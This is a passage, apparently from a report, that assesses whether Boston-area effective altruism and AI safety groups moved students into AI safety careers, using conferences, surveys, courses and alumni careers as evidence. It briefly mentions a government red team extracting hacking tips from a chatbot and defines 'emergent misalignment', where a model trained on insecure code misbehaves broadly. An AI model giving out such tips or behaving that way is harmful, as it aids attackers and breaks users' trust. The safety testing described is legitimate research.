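CEA admits the applicants it thinks will do the most good with what they learn. An app lists the attendees, their employers, and the subjects they want help with or can help others with. Attendees use it to book meetings of about half an hour with one another. There are also talks and workshops, but many people spend most of the weekend in these private meetings.

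A student organiser from Claremont, California, had 19 conversations at EAGx Boston in 2022, many of them about AI. The student thought that technical researchers tended to assume someone else would handle policy, while policy people assumed the same about the technical problem. People at the conference also disagreed about how to recruit. Some wanted to expose many students to EA and look for the few who took to it at once, much as Ben Kuhn had at Harvard. Others thought long courses could bring out potential that a quick filter would miss.

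AI was a prominent topic at the 2023 conference. A recruiter for GiveWell, attending for the first time, ran a booth at the career fair opposite the AI organisations, and later joked that all of EA's software engineers were moving into AI safety research. GiveWell is best known for its global health charities, but the recruiter considered AI safety the most important problem and hoped to work on it eventually. There were also parties on the last night for people concerned with animal welfare and kidney donation.

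Attendees of all EA Global conferences since 2018, in every city and online, rated them 8.6 out of 10 on average and judged them five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. These people had chosen to come, and most couldn't know what the alternative would have produced. Some effects also take years to appear. Angelina Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and CEA's head of events wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later, the head of events invited Li to consider joining the events team, and Li took the job.

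### Meetups

Rationalist meetups, which had faded after Citadel closed, have revived around LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 local members held a reading group on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In 2026 they met to compare events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote it.

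Both texts come from writers the community already followed, so members did not have to look far for an opinion at either event. The second was probably the better test of their reasoning, because everyone can see when a forecast with specific dates turns out to be wrong.

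## Did the scene move people into AI safety work, and how strong is the evidence?

Several people who ran groups in Boston and Cambridge now have prominent jobs in AI safety. This doesn't prove that the scene led them there, because a group for people who worry about AI will attract some who were already heading into the field. The scene's effect is the difference between what these people did and what they would have done without its dinners, courses and offices.

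### Where the organisers went

The earliest examples come from Citadel, the rationalist house in Somerville. Baron and Beal wrote in their review of 2018 that many people from the community around it had moved on to work that effective altruists consider a priority, at places including DeepMind's safety team, CFAR and the relaunched LessWrong. They gave no names or totals. Victoria Krakovna, who joined the DeepMind team, credits the rationality community with changing her mind about AI safety. But much of that community was online, and she might have come across the same arguments without moving to Boston.

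Stephen Casper designed most of the Arete Fellowship as a Harvard undergraduate. He later did a doctorate at MIT and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School.

Xander Davies, who co-founded HAIST, joined the founding team of the same British institute. There he set up a group that attacks the safeguards on leading AI models, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by OATML, the Oxford research group where he is also a doctoral student. He was still leading this work in May 2026, when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that he had chosen it over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team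 reports such weaknesses to the companies so that they can fix them.

Sam Marks, who adapted HAIST's introductory course with Davies, leads a team at Anthropic that works on making models honest and auditing their alignment. His case shows how hard it is to assign credit. MATS's *Sam Marks* places him in the summer 2022 class of MATS, a research training programme that brought 31 fellows together with mentors and finished with eight weeks in Berkeley. He organised the large Harvard course only that autumn, so it can't have recruited him. HAIST's first reading group, in spring 2022, may have played some part. He later studied what happens inside neural networks as a postdoctoral researcher under David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston.

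Nikola Jurković was president of Harvard's undergraduate EA group in 2023 and deputy director of the AI safety group by 2024. He interned for part of 2024 at METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024).

These impressive careers mostly belong to people who built the groups, and people rarely build a group around a subject they don't already care about. Davies, for example, knew the arguments about AI risk before HAIST existed. Running the group could still have helped him and the others by introducing them to researchers and giving them something to show employers. The groups more likely sped up these careers than started them.

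The relevant people are therefore those who joined later. *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a job advert from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), reports that some members of CBAI's first summer fellowship, in 2025, went on to Redwood Research and to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Fellows also had papers accepted at major machine learning conferences. The advert gives no names or numbers, and CBAI wrote it to attract applicants. CBAI also interviews candidates for the fellowship, so it picks people who already look likely to succeed. But the fellowship probably deserves some of the credit, because it gave fellows mentors and a project in the kind of work these employers do, and the jobs followed soon after.

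### Counting papers

MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. It admits people from across the Boston area who have taken its introductory course or have equivalent experience, so the total can include work by people who were already researchers when they joined.

Harvard's group published much more detail. It reported that members released over 24 papers and governance works between 1 June 2024 and the start of the autumn term. Some of this was serious work by undergraduates. Rowan Wang, who was due to graduate in 2027, contributed to a method that detects harmful patterns in a model's internal activity and diverts its output before it finishes a dangerous answer. Cole Salvador, a year ahead, wrote a policy report on how a government regulator could license large AI projects. Benjamin Edelman, who had just finished a doctorate, was about to start a fellowship at the US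 AI Safety Institute.

The total is a poor measure of recruitment, though. The group describes about 25 works, including three on MRI scans and one on fairness in image search. Nine of the 25 involved Marks, by then at Anthropic, or Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. The AI Safety Student Team acknowledges that many members "come to AISST equipped to contribute" while others learn in its courses. The undergraduates are better evidence, since they had less time to become researchers before they joined. But a Harvard student able to help write such papers would probably have done research in some field anyway, so the group may mainly have influenced which subject they chose.

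### What participants reported

The organisers of the autumn 2022 course at Harvard asked participants how seriously they were considering a career in AI safety. The average answer rose from 4.7 out of 10 before the course to 7.4 after it. The organisers warned that part of the rise was probably due to selection, meaning the people who answered at the end were not a representative sample of those who started.

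Across both universities, about 60 of the 130 people who enrolled were still attending near the end of term. If each of those 60 had moved up by 2.7 points and nobody else had moved, the average rise among everyone who enrolled would be about 1.2 points. This roughly illustrates how much dropout could matter, but it isn't an estimate of the real effect, because the survey covered only Harvard, where fewer people dropped out.

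The real effect could also be smaller than that. At Harvard about 40% of participants left, and the final survey had a response rate of about 65%. If that means 65% of those who stayed, the 7.4 comes from fewer than four in ten of the people who began. If those people had been just as keen on the first day, and the course changed nobody's mind, everyone else would have needed to start at an average of about 3 to produce the original 4.7. That is a plausible answer from curious students. The 4.7 is also uncertain, because only about 45% answered the first survey. Comparing each person's two answers would have removed much of the problem.

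A similar online course, also built on Richard Ngo's curriculum, followed its participants for longer. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) reports that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. Jobs are a better measure than intentions, but these participants had also signed up because the subject interested them, and some would have entered the field without a course. It would help to ask people who now work in AI safety what brought them in, with the Boston groups among the possible answers, though they could only guess what they would otherwise have done.

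In March 2026 MAIA and AISST held a weekend workshop for students from several universities' AI safety groups. A Carnegie Mellon University student left an unusually useful record of their opinions, written during the flight there and published in *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026). The student was "very anti-company in general" and suspected AI companies of exaggerating the race with China to escape regulation. They also thought the world would not end within five years and that nobody should drop out of university over it.

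At the workshop, a speaker from Anthropic had the audience estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. Many people there expected AI to surpass humans within two to six years. By the first night the student thought working at OpenAI might not be wrong for someone with good intentions, and by the flight home they accepted that AI might soon automate research. The student also felt strangely alone for a couple of days, and learned that others had felt the same after such workshops.

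The student's plans changed much less. They still intended to go to graduate school and still wanted far stricter regulation, although they now felt they should do more outside research as well. The student was only one attendee and already belonged to an AI safety group, so we can't tell from this account how the workshop usually affects people. But the account does record opinions from before and after the workshop, which the course survey could not reliably compare.

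### What Harvard students think

The groups might also have influenced students who never considered a career in the field. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) sent a survey to every Harvard undergraduate in April 2024. They received 326 responses and kept the 273 that passed an attention check. About 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A similar share expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost every respect within 30 years.

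Students can easily agree with a statement about something that doesn't worry them much, and their own words suggest that extinction was seldom their main concern. When asked to name their biggest worries about AI, 44 wrote about lost jobs and nine about extinction.

Two of the four authors, including Jurković, came from AISST. Their membership is little reason to doubt the results, because the student government had commissioned the survey and the authors published the questions and their checks on the sample. A bigger problem is that computer science students were more likely to respond. Students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree about extinction, so the figure for the whole college may be somewhat lower than 40%. The authors thought the imbalance was too small to affect the results much.

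These opinions can't be credited to AISST, because the survey has no earlier figure for comparison and by 2024 students could hear about AI risk almost anywhere. The statement on extinction came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit outside Boston, and hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed it. Almost nine in ten of the students were using AI, and 85% had been surprised by how good it had become.

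### Other ways in

More than half of the students in that survey wished Harvard had more classes on the future effects of AI. In autumn 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer science professor, taught one on AI safety that was also open to MIT students. He limited the number of places, and Barak (2025) explains in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that applicants first had to repeat a published experiment on "emergent misalignment". This occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

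Three of his students described why they enrolled. Jay Chooi helped run AISST, Natalia Siwek had read a book about alignment over the summer, and Atticus Wang, a mathematics student at MIT, had started paying attention to safety after seeing AI solve competition problems. Neither Siwek nor Wang mentions EA or a student group. Three accounts are too few to show how common each route is, but they show that by 2025 a student could become interested in AI safety through a book or the news and then study it for credit.

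The course had 65 students, about half as many as the student groups had enrolled in autumn 2022. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences collected evaluations from 44 of them (Harvard FAS, 2025). Of the 35 who gave an overall rating, 23 called the course excellent. As with the student groups, the clearest effect was on someone who already wanted to work in AI safety research, who wrote that the course had strengthened that desire. Another student, who was not very frightened of AI, valued the introduction but said it had not led them to change their research interests completely. A third complained that the course treated the AI industry's safety work "as gospel" and left too little time to question it.

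Some MIT students have turned to political organising through Radius, an ethics programme that former Manhattan Project physicists founded during the Vietnam War. *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT* (Marx 2026) includes Jamie Feinberg's account of the programme's opening event that September, where Alice Cai, a doctoral student, asked who was scared about AI safety. All of the roughly 50 students raised their hands. The programme's director says that three years earlier, hardly anyone raised a hand when about 100 students and researchers at a symposium were asked about concerns. The contrast is weak evidence about MIT as a whole because the audiences were very different, and people who attend an ethics programme's event on AI are likely to be worried about it.

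The Radius students have supported a proposed Massachusetts law on AI and joined a national student walkout against the development of the most advanced systems. Many of them also take part in MAIA, the safety group, so Radius is partly a new way for people MAIA had already reached to do something other than read papers and apply for research jobs.

### Objections to the recruiting

One old complaint is that Boston's best people leave for the San Francisco Bay Area. That hurts the local groups but matters much less for reducing the risk from AI, since Davies's work is just as useful in London as it would be in Cambridge. People also have more reasons to stay than they did in 2018. Marks could do his postdoctoral research at Northeastern, Casper found a professorship at Harvard, and CBAI now pays fellows to come to the area.

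HAIST's founders acknowledged in 2022 that their group could make AI more dangerous. They said that students they introduced to AI might later help build harmful systems, and that drawing attention to human-level AI at Harvard could have effects they didn't expect. They also said they were working to reduce these risks.

Safety research can also speed up AI directly, as it did when companies used work on learning from human preferences to make chatbots that people wanted to pay for. Casper, who has gone further than most critics, told Shapira in an interview about AI risk that he would prefer less alignment research. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a few companies controlling very powerful AI, so he favours taxes and regulation to restrain them.

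The usual reply is that talented computer science students will hear about AI with or without a safety group, and that a group at least gives them a reason to work on its dangers. This is persuasive for students who were already doing machine learning, as Davies was, but weaker for the mathematicians HAIST sought out through their advanced classes, some of whom might never have entered the field otherwise. The groups counted safety papers but not the members who went on to make AI more capable, so their figures don't settle the question.

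Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues more broadly that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The careers of people around the scene and its funders give some support to the claim that it is too close to AI companies. Marks works at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the Boston groups' work, left to help design the character of Anthropic's AI (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Kaufman expects Anthropic's employees to become major donors to EA causes. The first evening at the workshop also made the Carnegie Mellon student, a critic of the companies, more comfortable with working for them.

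People who take these jobs can answer that the companies have the most advanced models, and that someone who cares about safety should be there when the models are trained. edwardf8 heard this view from many people at the workshop, a good number of whom also supported strict regulation. The argument is reasonable for an individual, but when many people in a movement act on it, the movement's members may find it harder to call for a halt to work that pays their friends' salaries.

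The local scene has also produced other kinds of careers. Davies tests the companies' models for a government, at an institute where The New York Times found that many staff had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. The institute has no power to regulate, so it relies on the companies to fix the problems it finds. Casper is more independent still. He has never worked for big tech and never will, according to his Harvard Kennedy School profile.
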